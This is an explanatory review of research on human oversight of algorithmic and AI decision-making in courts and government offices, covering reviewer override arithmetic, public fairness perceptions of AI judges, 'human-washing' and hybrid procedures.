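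That could mean that judges wasted good advice or that the advice was poor, and there is some evidence for each. Most of these tools are simple formulas based on facts such as age and criminal record, and in the field trial the tool alone misclassified defendants more often than the judges did. A better algorithm might do more. In simulations, Kleinberg and colleagues' machine-learning model could have cut either crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%.

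In laboratory work, Green and Chen found that people who received an algorithm's advice predicted better than people without it, but significantly worse than the algorithm alone. Combining the two therefore improved on the human's predictions but not on the algorithm's, so how good the combination looks depends on which one it is compared with.

Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and found that some did improve on the algorithm's recommendations when they overrode them. Those judges were much less likely to release defendants when the case involved violence or aggravating circumstances. The researchers had to collect these facts separately, from the case reports. The weaker judges tended to jail people who had an out-of-state address, which predicts very little.

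Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign in this literature that judges rely too heavily on the tools. It would be rash to assume the same of the housing officer, who has six minutes per file and a manager who counts how many letters go out.

Researchers have tested language models in court mostly to assist judges rather than to recommend outcomes. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani trial judges into three groups. One got JudgeGPT, an assistant built on Pakistani law, and training in how to use it. Another got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the course. In a district with the median share of judges who had both the tool and the training in using it, courts resolved 6.3% more cases a year. Appeals fell slightly, and measures of writing quality rose slightly.

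The training made judges use the tool about four times as much, and steered them towards improving and summarising text and away from open legal questions, where answers are harder to check. This is the best evidence so far that AI can speed up courts without visible damage. It is weaker evidence that the judgments were right, since people have many reasons for not appealing, even when a judgment is wrong.

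### What a reviewer adds and takes away

Huq's point that reviewers also turn right answers into wrong ones can be put as arithmetic.

Suppose the AI gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases right and 100 wrong. The first reviewer overturns 40 of the wrong answers, a catch rate of 40%, and 90 of the right ones, a false override rate of 10%. That leaves 900 + 40 − 90 = 850 right answers, so the city would have done better without her. The second reviewer also catches 40 wrong answers but overturns only 18 right ones, or 2%, which leaves 922 right answers.

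The first reviewer doesn't look incompetent. She is four times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one, which takes some skill. But there are nine times as many right answers for her to spoil, so a reviewer helps only if her catch rate is more than nine times her false override rate. In general, the ratio of the two rates has to exceed the ratio of the AI's right answers to its wrong ones, and that gets demanding quickly:

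| AI's right answers per 1,000 | Catch rate must exceed false override rate by a factor of | Highest useful false override rate for a reviewer who catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 4 | 10% |
| 900 | 9 | 4.4% |
| 970 | about 32 | 1.2% |
| 990 | 99 | 0.4% |

The third row shows what happens if the housing officer ignores the recommendation and decides every file herself, with her usual 8% error rate. If her mistakes are unrelated to the system's, she corrects about 28 of its 30 errors. But she also overturns about 78 of its 970 right answers, so the number of correct decisions falls to 920, which is just her own accuracy. Courts and regulators want this independent judgement from her, but in this example it leads to about 50 fewer correct decisions than accepting every recommendation.

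By the same count, rubber-stamping does no harm, because an official who never changes anything keeps all 970. This is a problem for anyone who adds a human check for procedural reasons and then defends it on accuracy, since a careless official can score higher than a careful one. It also creates a bad incentive, because a city that notices its overrides are lowering the score may tell officers to override less, leaving a check in name only. Meliniotis (2026), writing about construction disputes in *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, has a similar fear that hybrid decisions could hollow out the idea of judgment from within.

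The count treats all mistakes as equal, but the city does not have to. If the city thinks leaving children in a damp room is much worse than housing a family a year too early, it might reasonably accept fewer correct decisions overall so that fewer children are left in damp rooms.

The city can also have the officer focus on the files where the AI is most often wrong. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 files contain a letter about the state of the flat, and 20 of the system's 30 mistakes are among them. The AI is right in only 80% of those files, so the officer improves the total if the share of errors she catches is more than four times the share of right answers she wrongly overturns. If she catches 60% of the errors and wrongly overturns 10% of the right answers, she fixes 12 decisions and spoils 8, raising the total from 970 to 974. With the same rates across all 1,000 files, she would fix 18 and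 spoil 97, lowering the total to 891. Four extra right answers is a small gain, but a person has also read the letters from the hundred families who wrote to the city.

She may do better still if she corrects the facts the system uses but leaves its weighing of them alone. If the council has ruled that an unusable bedroom doesn't count, she can read the letter, send an inspector, correct the number of bedrooms and rerun the file. The judges who improved on their algorithm seem to have done something similar, by noticing what it had left out.

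If the council has not ruled on how much damp is too much, somebody has to decide, and a human check can't make that decision less accurate because there is no agreed right answer. The conflict between procedure and results is sharpest over questions that have a right answer but take judgement to reach, such as whether the damp will come back after the repair. A city that insists on an official's judgement for these questions may have to accept more wrong answers, and those will affect other applicants for the same flats.

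## How the public sees AI in the courtroom

The reviewer who fixed 40 wrong files and got 90 right ones wrong made the city's decisions worse. People may still see those decisions as more legitimate when they hear that a human checked every file. Researchers have studied this effect most closely for courts, usually by giving members of the public a short description of a case, called a vignette, and asking how fair the procedure was.

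### Why losers accept a ruling

Courts rule against somebody in nearly every case and can't force every loser to comply, so they rely on most people complying voluntarily. In 1984 the American psychologist Tom Tyler asked 1,575 residents of Chicago about their dealings with the police and the courts. People who saw the authorities as legitimate were more likely to obey the law, and whether they saw them that way depended more on how fairly they had been treated than on whether they had won. Research on procedural justice, a field Tyler did much to build, describes what people find fair but doesn't establish whether they are right.

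*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reviews research on perceived fairness and identifies two findings that matter for AI judges. First, people rate a procedure as fairer if they could tell their side of the story, partly because what they say may change the result. The effect often persists when their words are unlikely to change it, because being allowed to speak marks them as members of the community, but it disappears if they decide the hearing is a sham. Second, people want reasons, losers more than winners, and accept them more readily when they are specific and seem sincere.

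A defendant might not feel heard by an algorithm, even if it transcribes every word, and some systems reach their results through calculations that nobody can explain in plain words. But people also respond to computers socially. In one study, they rated a computer more favorably when that same computer asked for the rating.

### The human-AI fairness gap

The human-AI fairness gap is how much less fair people rate the same decision when a machine rather than a human made it. Experiments in 2022 were the first to measure it clearly for court cases.

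Chen and colleagues wrote three stories about a 25-year-old called John Smith, who loses in all of them. In one, he fails to get a refund for a $2,500 camera that he says has a smudge on the lens. In another, the police find four pounds of marijuana in his car and the court keeps him in jail until his trial. In the last, he robs a bank, the teller dies of a heart attack, and he gets the maximum sentence for manslaughter, fifteen years.

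The 1,710 participants were a nationally representative sample of Americans, and each read one story in one of eight versions. The decision-maker was a human or an algorithm, John got a hearing or didn't, and the reasoning was either as easy to follow as a flowchart or too complex to describe simply. When John had a hearing before the algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words for it. Every version presented the decision-maker as highly competent. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the procedure was fair.

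On average, the algorithm scored 0.47 lower than the human. A hearing and understandable reasoning each added about 0.3. A second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, found a gap of 0.58 and gains of 0.29 from a hearing and 0.30 from understandable reasoning. The hearing raised the algorithm's score about as much as the judge's.

In the bail experiment, an algorithm that heard John and reasoned in a way he could follow scored about the same as a human judge who did neither. The paper calls this algorithmic offsetting. But a judge who also hears John and reasons clearly gets the same two boosts and stays about half a point ahead. Offsetting is therefore most promising where people now get no hearing at all, because a machine that gave them one would be compared with a fairly poor human procedure.

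Half a point is a modest gap next to some other differences in the same data. In the first experiment, the kind of tribunal affected fairness ratings more than whether a human sat on it. Human arbitrators who refused John a refund in the camera dispute scored 3.59, while an algorithm that kept him in jail scored 4.22 and a human judge deciding bail scored 4.63. The arbitrators probably scored lower because people distrust arbitration, which the seller's terms had forced on John.

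Participants also estimated how often the decision-maker was right, and rated its thoroughness, its understanding of John's perspective and whether John would feel he had been able to make his case (voice). Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap, thoroughness for 27%, understanding for 12% and voice for 2%. So people rated the algorithm lower mostly because they thought it was worse at the job, even though they had read in the vignette that it was very accurate.

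This analysis assumes that nothing else shaped both the beliefs and the fairness ratings, which nobody can check. Someone who dislikes the idea of a robot judge may call it inaccurate for that reason. If the analysis is right, though, the gap could shrink or even reverse as people come to believe that machines judge accurately. The participants answered in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so their beliefs may already have changed.

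### Adding a judge

Few courts have let a machine decide whole cases. Far more often, a judge sees a machine's recommendation and makes the final decision, and the 2022 experiments didn't test that arrangement.

*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. The decision came from a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had final authority. Participants judged the algorithm alone to be less fair than the human alone. Adding the human reviewer eliminated the gap, "even when human scrutiny is minimal".

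In an earlier version of the study, with more than 4,800 observations, each participant assessed one kind of court, where the judge conducted either a thorough review or a brief one, according to a seminar notice from the Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics (ACLE, 2025). The brief review was enough to close the gap completely. In 2022, closing it had taken both a hearing and reasoning that John could follow, which would take a court much more time and money than a brief review.

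The effect was complete among White participants and among conservatives, but only partial among Black liberals. This may be because a judge reassures people only as far as they trust judges. *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making* (Fine, Berthelot and Marsh, 2025) cites survey data in which 84% of Black adults said that the courts and police treat Black people less fairly than White people. Someone who sees judges as a source of unfairness has less reason to object when a machine replaces the judge, and less reason to be reassured when the judge returns. This explanation fits the earlier version of the study, in which the gap between robot and human courts was much smaller among Black participants. It fits less well with Fine and her colleagues' own experiment, in which Black participants rated judges as more legitimate than White or Hispanic participants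 did.

A smaller experiment had similar results to the large one. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (European Conference on Information Systems, 2026), Demir, Rose and colleagues gave 264 people the same legal decision, attributed to a human judge, an AI judge, or a human and an AI together. People who thought an AI judge had made it rated it as less fair, both in its procedure and in how it treated the person concerned. They rated the hybrid decision much like the human one, but with 264 people spread over three versions, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference between those two.

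Fine and colleagues recruited 1,800 Americans, with equal numbers of Black, Hispanic and White participants. Half read about bail and half about sentencing. The judge in the story relied on expertise alone, on expertise and an AI tool, or entirely on the tool. Participants filled in the usual rating scales and also picked words from a list to describe what they had read. Positive words such as "honesty" scored +1 and negative ones such as "biased" scored −1.

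| Judge in the story | Legitimacy (1–5) | Procedural justice (1–5) | Word score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on expertise | 3.32 | 3.44 | 7.20 |
| Uses expertise and an AI tool | 3.24 | 3.35 | 5.59 |
| Relies fully on the AI tool | 3.14 | 3.21 | 1.41 |

The judge who used both scored slightly lower than the judge who used none, but the difference on the two scales is under a tenth of a point. The judge in the bottom row is more interesting because he relied fully on the tool, which makes him close to a rubber stamp, and participants clearly didn't like him. The drop in his scores looks small on the legitimacy scale but very large in the word scores. The legitimacy scale is probably less sensitive here, since most of its items are about judges in general ("Judges are fair and impartial"), and one short story is unlikely to change people's view of the whole profession.

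People who read that a judge's review was brief rated the procedure as highly as a purely human one, while people who read that a judge relied fully on the AI rated the judge lower. These results can both be right. A reader told about a brief review can suppose that the judge looked, found nothing wrong and agreed, but the phrase "relies fully" rules that out. If this is the explanation, the public does object to rubber-stamping, but even the appearance of a brief check is enough to remove the objection.

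### Which part of judging people would automate

In *Algorithms in the court*, Barysė and Sarel (2023) divided judging into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an outcome, and carrying out the decision, which includes writing it up. For each stage, 269 people in Lithuania chose the level of automation, from none to full, that they thought would best ensure a fair verdict.

For gathering information, 40% chose the intermediate level, at which the computer collects and filters material and highlights what is relevant. Only 17% to 21% chose that level for each of the later stages, where preferences shifted towards less automation by about half a step on a five-step scale. At the low level of automation for choosing the outcome, the judge and the computer both rank the options and the judge's ranking prevails. The judge therefore has to work out an answer too, rather than just look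 briefly at a finished recommendation.

Lawyers wanted even less automation in carrying out the decision than other people did. The paper suggests that they may be more conservative, have learned from experience, or be protecting their income, part of which comes from submitting arguments before the judge writes the verdict. Quebec's chief judges are just as wary, though they have no such income to protect.

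The researchers recruited a convenience sample through a legal news site, Facebook groups and personal contacts, and over half the respondents had been to court in some role. The sample can't represent Lithuania or anywhere else. Still, the answers raise a doubt about the public's instincts, because people were most relaxed about automating the gathering of information, and an omission at that stage invalidated the Australian minister's decision in Peko-Wallsend.

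### Human-washing

Based on their 2026 result, Chen and colleagues warn that if people don't distinguish a thorough review from a token one, nominal oversight "may legitimize substantively flawed algorithmic processes" in the public's eyes. The researchers call this human-washing.

Suppose a court uses an algorithm to recommend who gets bail. The algorithm confuses John Smith's record with that of another John Smith, who skipped three hearings, and recommends jail. At first no human reviews the recommendations, the public objects, and newspapers start looking for mistakes. The court then gives a judge one minute to review each case. The judge sees three missed hearings and agrees, so John stays in jail. The algorithm hasn't improved, but the procedure now seems as fair as an ordinary court's, and people who might have pressed the court to fix the records have less reason to do so.

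Courts could end up with brief reviews without anyone intending it. A thorough review takes far more of a judge's time than a brief one and, on these results, does not increase public acceptance. A court administrator who looks at the budget and the opinion surveys will see no reason to pay for thorough reviews.

Fear of public blame also does not excuse a court for deferring to an algorithm. Ethicists have worried that judges will follow an algorithm because they fear being punished for departing from it. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested this in two survey experiments on three representative samples of Americans. They found no support for the patterns of blame they had predicted, whether or not the judge agreed with the algorithm. The judge in John's case therefore seems free to disagree with the algorithm, at least as far as public blame is concerned.

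Human-washing also differs from the offsetting that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2022. A hearing lets John say that he is the other John Smith, and reasoning he can follow shows him the three hearings he is wrongly said to have missed, so both give him a way to correct the mistake. The brief review gives him only the judge's name, unless the judge happens to notice the mistake. But a court could abuse the earlier remedies too. Chen and colleagues had already imagined courts holding long hearings that could never change the outcome, or giving soothing but false explanations.

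### From seeming legitimate to being legitimate

One argument is that if people find a brief review as fair as a judge's own decision, then a ruling made after one is legitimate. There is a serious case for at least part of this argument.

A court can't protect people if others ignore its rulings. A landlord can keep a tenant's deposit, and a violent ex-partner can break an order to stay away. If people would resist a machine's rulings but comply with the same rulings after a judge has glanced at them, the judge's glance helps everyone who depends on the court. Public acceptance may also deserve some weight for its own sake. Chen and colleagues suggest that if ordinary people think a process without a hearing is unfair, that alone is some reason to hold hearings. David Beetham's appeal to people's own beliefs seems to support the same conclusion.

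The argument from compliance, however, would work just as well if the judge never opened the file, or if the court invented the judge, as long as nobody found out. It gives the court a reason to want people to believe its rulings are legitimate, but no reason to think they are. It also goes beyond the data, because these experiments did not test whether people obey rulings. The link between rating a procedure as fair and obeying the result comes from older research, nearly all of it about human authorities.

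The argument from people's beliefs is better. The story told participants that the review was brief, so a defender of the signature can fairly say that those who approved knew what they were approving. But each of them read only one version, so nobody had to say whether a brief review is as good as a thorough one. People who see a single option often judge it by its general type ("a judge checked it") without thinking about how much checking there was. When the Lithuanian respondents had to choose how much the judge should do, they wanted a good deal more than a brief review.

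The participants' expectations of the review also matter. The 2022 analysis suggests that people prefer human judges mainly because they expect them to be more accurate and thorough. If that carries over to hybrid decisions, which nobody has shown, people approve of a quick look because they believe it catches mistakes. The research that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review shows that some judges do catch mistakes, but the judge who had one minute for John's case caught nothing. Approval that rests on a false belief about catching mistakes doesn't justify the arrangement by the approvers' own standards.

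Other participants may instead have thought that somebody with authority should put their name to the decision and be there to complain to. A brief review does meet that standard. This is the authorisation view of legitimacy, and a reasonable person can hold it. The ratings don't show how many participants were thinking this way and how many were overestimating the judge.

If people give a thorough review and a brief one the same score, a court can't use the score to tell which it is providing. So the 2026 result can't show that a judge's signature alone makes a ruling legitimate. It also doesn't quite show that people fail to notice when a judge signs without a real review, because a brief review is still some review, and the judge who relied fully on the tool did lose approval.

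That loss also gives a court that cares only about compliance a reason to make its reviews real. If people accept decisions because they imagine a real check, their acceptance lasts only until somebody learns that there wasn't one. In Esquel, people found out because the judge forgot to delete a chatbot's remark. This reason is weaker for a court that is better at hiding the lack of review, so it can't replace the view that defendants are owed a real review whether or not they would ever find out it was missing.

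### Readers with nothing at stake

Participants in these experiments spend only a few minutes rating the treatment of a fictional man, John Smith. In the 2022 experiments, between 19% and 24% of them couldn't correctly recall whether he had got a hearing, moments after reading about it. Careless reading blurs differences between versions of a story. The gap between human and machine was obvious enough to show up anyway, but careless reading could help to hide the subtler difference between a thorough review and a brief one. If some participants in the 2026 experiments barely noticed how long the judge took, their equal ratings are weaker evidence of indifference to rubber-stamping than they seem.

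A person in jail would read more carefully than the participants did, but it's hard to guess what he would think. He might care far more than they did about whether the judge opened his file, or he might care only about getting out.

*Judged by Robots* (Locci and Massoni, 2025) comes a little closer to real stakes. It used a public good game with punishment, in which players gain when everyone contributes to a common pot, but each is tempted to hold back and can lose money for doing so. Players who had seriously broken the rules preferred to be punished by an algorithm when they didn't know how harsh the penalty would be. Participants rated human and algorithmic punishers about equally fair, except when the human chose a milder penalty, in which case they rated the human higher.

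That exception is a problem for decisions that a judge only signs. A judge who approves every recommendation never shows mercy that the machine didn't recommend, so if people value human judges for their mercy, signing alone doesn't provide it. But the game is weak evidence that the fairness gap disappears once people have something to lose, because losing a few euros is not much like losing a year of liberty, and the task differed in other ways too.

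There is almost no evidence from real litigants. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60% relied on ordinary surveys and 12% on survey experiments, and the United States accounted for 28%. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice*, an evidence review from July 2026, found no study of how people in the UK justice system were affected when AI helped handle their cases. Evaluators had mostly asked the tools' operators, who reported saving time.

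Courts that are piloting AI could fill this gap with fairly little extra work. They already know who won and how long the judge had the file open. They would also need to tell litigants plainly what the AI did and what the judge did, ask them how fair they thought the process was, and record whether the losers paid, appealed or ignored the ruling.

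## How the public sees AI in government offices

Most dealings with the state never reach a judge, and the courtroom results may not apply to them. When people apply to an office for a permit, a benefit, a school place or a flat, the office usually decides without a hearing, so they lose less if a machine decides than they would in court. Offices also settle questions that affect whole districts, such as where to put wind turbines, and people may want a say in those even though none of them has an individual case.

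### Having a say

In April 2019, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 members of a volunteer survey panel about the European Union's annual budget. Each participant read that politicians decided alone, that an AI system decided alone, or that politicians chose among the system's suggestions. Participants rated the input, throughput and output legitimacy of the arrangement they read about from 1 to 5.

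Participants in Starke and Lünich's study gave politicians deciding alone an average score of only 1.90 on input, meaning whether people like themselves could take part and be heard. Politicians with AI suggestions scored about a quarter of a point lower, and AI alone about half a point lower. Starke and Lünich found no difference between politicians with and without AI suggestions on the quality of the process or on results. AI alone scored worse than politicians alone on every measure, including results, where the researchers had expected it to score higher.

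In *With AI through the energy crisis*, Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) applied nearly the same measures to decisions about where to build wind turbines, which Germans take to court. A 2022 law requires wind turbines on 2% of the country's land by 2032, up from 0.5%. Half of Germans accept onshore wind farms in general, but only 35% accept one within 500 metres of their home.

The 1,205 participants roughly matched the German population in age, gender and education. Some read about a hybrid procedure, in which an AI system proposed turbine sites that needed the regional authority's approval. The system used technical and geographical data and data on how far local people accepted turbines. Others read that a citizens' council chose the sites before the same authority approved them.

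The procedure with the council scored 0.23 higher on input, on a five-point scale. The researchers detected no difference in throughput, in whether people expected the procedure to achieve its goals, or in whether they accepted the decision. The sample was large enough to make these null results informative. For throughput, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.09 in the AI's favour to 0.11 in the council's, so any real gap is probably very small.

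The gap on input is weaker evidence about AI, because German planning offices don't routinely use citizens' councils and the human procedure was therefore more participatory than the usual one. Ordinary people took part in one version, while the other used only data about them. Lünich and colleagues point this out and suggest that the gap might shrink if the comparison were with normal office procedure. The result does support the idea that collecting data on people's opinions doesn't feel like asking them. If the city stopped consulting tenants and fed their complaints into the AI adviser instead, tenants would probably notice the loss.

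People's opinion of wind power strongly predicted whether they accepted the decision (a standardised coefficient of 0.63), while who picked the sites made no detectable difference (0.02). Trust in politicians and trust in AI were also associated with higher ratings. Trust in AI made more difference to throughput ratings and to acceptance under the hybrid procedure. The average difference between procedures can therefore be zero even when one group likes the change and another dislikes it.

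Half of the participants also read a quotation from the economics minister, Robert Habeck, who described energy as a weapon. Reading it made them more likely to see national security as part of the decision but didn't change how they compared the two procedures. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that a crisis makes people more willing to accept a government's use of AI. But the survey took place in the summer of 2022, a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Even participants who hadn't read the quotation had reason to worry about energy, which may have hidden an effect.

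General surveys suggest more resistance to AI in government than people seem to show towards a specific procedure in which an authority has to approve the AI's proposals. In one German survey that the researchers cite, only about 15% of respondents favoured using AI in political decisions.

### How much of the work the official does

In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) varied how much of the work the official did. They recruited 1,598 Americans through MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave each three stories. In the first, the police decide whether to search everyone in a small area for weapons. In the second, a school board admits applicants according to their chances of graduating. In the third, an immigration officer sends refugees to places where they are likely to find work.

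Each participant saw one of four divisions of labour, the same in all three stories. In one, the official worked alone. In another, the algorithm decided and nobody could overrule it. In the other two, the official and the algorithm worked together. When the official's involvement was high, the official always carried out a full analysis as well as the algorithm. When it was low, the decision usually rested on the algorithm alone, and the official only sometimes did an analysis. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7 without learning how any case turned out.

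| Who does the analysis | Police searches | School places | Refugee placement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| Algorithm, and always the official too | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| Algorithm, and sometimes the official too | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| Algorithm alone | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

All the averages are above the midpoint, and the highest is little more than half a point above the lowest. Participants liked high involvement even better than an official working alone, partly because they expected it to be more accurate. Beliefs about accuracy explained almost none of their dislike of the algorithm alone, whereas in the 2022 courtroom experiments such beliefs accounted for the largest single part of the fairness gap.

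In the low-involvement version, the official usually just went along with the algorithm, much like the housing officer who decides her fifth case of the morning but rubber-stamps her fifty-fifth. Participants knew this and still rated the arrangement about as fair as an official working alone.

In the 2026 courtroom experiments by Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, by contrast, a brief human review closed the fairness gap and a thorough one added nothing more. In both sets of results, a modest amount of human involvement was enough to put an arrangement on par with a human deciding alone. The results differ on whether further involvement adds anything.

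The difference in wording may explain much of this. In the courtroom stories, a thorough judge carefully examined the algorithm's recommendation, whereas a highly involved official analysed the whole case independently. Two separate analyses should catch more mistakes than one, and participants expected this arrangement to be the most accurate, at 5.2 out of 7 against 4.9 for the official alone. Spending longer reviewing a finished recommendation would probably improve accuracy less. The low-involvement versions also differed, since the judge who reviewed briefly still looked at each case, while the official skipped the analysis in most of them.

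People may also assume that a judge is careful without being told. If so, describing a thorough review would reassure them about a police officer but add little for a judge. Ratings in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment fit this idea but can't prove it. Adding an algorithm to a full human analysis raised the police officer's score by half a point but made no detectable difference to the school board's, which was already high.

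The samples could also matter, since 63% of the MTurk participants were men and most had a university degree. An experiment would have to test both wordings on the same people to separate these explanations.

### Cost, accuracy and appeals

Asking people to rate a single arrangement doesn't show what they would give up to have a human involved. *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) reports a conjoint experiment, which had people choose between alternatives. In December 2019, members of a British online panel of 2,143 people saw pairs of imaginary systems for processing applications and chose the one they preferred. A short table listed each system's features, including its cost, its accuracy and whether applicants could appeal. The researchers drew the features at random, so they could work out how much each one raised or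 lowered the chance that people would choose a system.

Every system used AI, and an administrator's share of the decision ranged from none to 75%. One task was about work visas and the other about parking permits. Half the participants read that officials granted parking permits by location, with little discretion, and the other half read that officials granted them by need and caring responsibilities, with a lot of discretion. The table gives the change in a system's chance of being chosen, in percentage points.

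| Feature of the system | Work visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate instead of 80% | +8 | +7 | +4 |
| 99% accurate instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Costs £100 per application instead of £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| No appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| Administrator makes 75% of the decision instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |

Human involvement helped only a little. For visas and for parking permits by location, halving the algorithm's errors from 20 in 100 to 10 was worth about twice as much as the largest increase in human involvement offered. A right of appeal was worth more than twice as much in all three tasks. The city could read this as support for openly automating the first decision and spending the money on a good appeals desk.

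Horvath and colleagues had also expected people to be more forgiving of a system's other faults, such as inaccuracy, if an administrator did more of the work. They found little sign of this. The main exception was parking permits under the low-discretion policy, where people minded a high price less if an administrator did most of the work, perhaps because they could see what they were paying for.

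The parking permits for people in need are the closest match to the housing case, since officials there had to judge people's circumstances. Participants preferred to cap the administrator's share of that task at 25%, and they did not prefer a share of 75% to none. Perhaps they feared that an official with discretion would have favourites, but the experiment didn't test that. Philosophers and judges tend to think that a person is most needed in matters of judgement, but at least some of the public seems to disagree.

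The results depend partly on the range of options. A system that makes 20 mistakes in 100 cases is much worse than one that makes a single mistake, so accuracy could strongly affect participants' answers. It is also unclear what it means for an algorithm to make 25% of a decision. Participants could imagine an administrator who weighs the algorithm's score, or an algorithm that decides every fourth case. They also saw each system's accuracy in a table, while people who apply for a real permit rarely learn it.

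The human share of a visa system mattered to people who would rather deal with an administrator than use a smartphone app, but it made little difference to those who preferred the app. In the first group, 47% chose a system when it involved no human and 54% when the human share was 75%. An office whose applicants are mostly elderly or dislike apps may therefore meet more resistance to automation than the averages imply.

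### Handing over control

A person might approve of each automated service but still dislike their combined effect. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) used principal-agent theory to study this. Economists and political scientists use the theory to study delegation, in which a principal, such as a voter or a minister, gives a task to an agent who often knows more about it and whom the principal can't fully observe. An agent can become harder to supervise or replace as it gets better at the task.

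The researchers treat AI as an agent of this kind, although it has no interests of its own, and identify three problems. People may be unable to assess how it reaches decisions. The state may come to depend on it because the officials who used to do the work have left or lost the skill. And people may be unable to contest its decisions. The researchers call this "failure by success" because the problems become visible only after the system has saved time and money and spread to more offices.

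About 1,200 people in the UK read short descriptions of tax administration, welfare benefits and bail decisions. Each description covered either how officials do the work now or how AI could do the routine parts and what the benefits would be. Some of the AI descriptions also had a paragraph on one of the three problems. After each description, participants rated from 1 to 7 their trust in the government and their sense of losing control.

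The favourable description of AI raised trust from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also raised the sense of losing control from 4.14 to about 4.5. When the description mentioned any one of the problems, the sense of losing control rose to about 5.4 and trust fell below the level for the officials. Roughly two thirds of these participants wanted the state to use less AI.

The use of AI itself probably didn't raise trust. Some participants read about officials working as they do now, while the others read about services using AI that were faster and better. Nobody read about officials who had become equally fast, so the promise of better service could explain the entire gain. The loss of control is stronger evidence of how people react to AI, because it appeared despite that promise.

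The warnings were also rather strong. People who have just read that AI decisions may be impossible to challenge will naturally say they have less control. These results predict how people would react if such a problem became news, but they don't show that most people already worry about it. Wuttke and colleagues also asked about the government as a whole, using statements about anonymous forces that control people's lives, so a tenant could agree with those statements and still be content with the housing office.

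Even so, the finding about contesting decisions fits the British permit experiment, in which people strongly preferred systems with a right of appeal. The two teams used different methods and worked more than five years apart, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone.

### When people distrust the official

Nearly all of this research comes from democracies, and most of it assumes that human involvement makes a decision more acceptable. China's Health Code is a good test of that assumption. *Seeing Like a State, Enacting Like an Algorithm* (Liu, 2021) describes it as a system for tracing contacts and assessing risk that served as a COVID-19 health passport.

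*Power in the Loop* (2026), a conference paper, reports how respondents judged a quarantine decision that misclassified them, in a situation where they were confident that they posed no risk. Some read that a big-data model alone had decided, and others that officials had taken part in the final decision. Those who read that officials had taken part were less likely to call the decision reasonable, even after the researchers accounted for respondents' trust in local and central government.

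Women, ethnic minorities and people with rural household registration, a status that Chinese law attaches to families, were more likely than others to consider the fully automated decision the more legitimate one. Members of the Communist Party were less likely to do so. The researchers suggest that the first three groups expect worse treatment from officials, while party members have connections and can benefit from officials' discretion.

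The paper's abstract gives no sample size or effect sizes, so it gives better grounds for doubt than for prediction. The study also had no democratic comparison group, so it can't show that authoritarian rule caused the result. Another possible cause is the mistake itself. If a machine quarantines a healthy person, its data may be wrong, but if an official also reviewed the case, someone could have corrected the mistake and didn't. The contrast between "human" and "automated" was also partly a matter of description, because Liu found from interviews and media reports that the Health Code relied on intensive human work that the public didn't see.

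The same pattern appears in milder form in the United States. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment, a police officer working alone scored about the same as the algorithm alone (4.51 against 4.50), though a human did better than the algorithm for school places and, less clearly, for refugees. The researchers link the police result to a loss of trust in the police after cases such as the murder of George Floyd in 2020. As with judges, officials may reassure people only as far as people trust them, and that trust can vary from person to person.

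Expectations of humans can also shift within minutes. Florian Stoeckel and three colleagues asked more than 11,000 people in eight European countries how likely they thought they were to face discrimination from human recruiters, and from AI, if they applied for a public-sector job. The researchers randomized the order of the two questions. People worried more about human recruiters if they had considered AI first, according to the University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* (2026). The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* reports that considering human recruiters first made people less worried about AI.

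In both orders, the comparison worked in the AI's favour. The university's accounts don't include the size of the effect, and an effect of question order may fade as soon as the survey is over. It still matters for interpreting the other experiments, because most of them described one arrangement at a time and left participants to supply their own comparison. Someone rating an algorithm for school places might have compared it with a wise headteacher or a biased one.

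Stoeckel takes this as a warning that officials who want people to accept an AI system could talk about how biased human decision-makers are and never show that the system is fair. People would think better of the AI even though it hadn't improved. The city would be doing this if it announced its AI adviser with a report on inconsistent housing officers, even if the report was entirely true.

### What an official can predict

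If the city tells its tenants that an AI adviser now prepares housing decisions and an officer makes them, it can expect, on average, little or no loss of perceived fairness compared with officers working alone. This was the result in the German and American experiments and in most of the courtroom ones. Letting the system decide alone would probably cause a modest loss, about a quarter of a point out of seven in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's data. If the city can afford only one improvement, the British results support reducing mistakes or improving the appeal process over adding a few minutes of an officer's time.

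The city can't predict from averages how its own tenants will react, because that depends on how its officers have treated them. A group that has had years of trouble with the housing office may prefer the AI, so advertising the officer's role could backfire. A good approval rating also doesn't show that the officers do their job, so human-washing is as possible here as in the courts.

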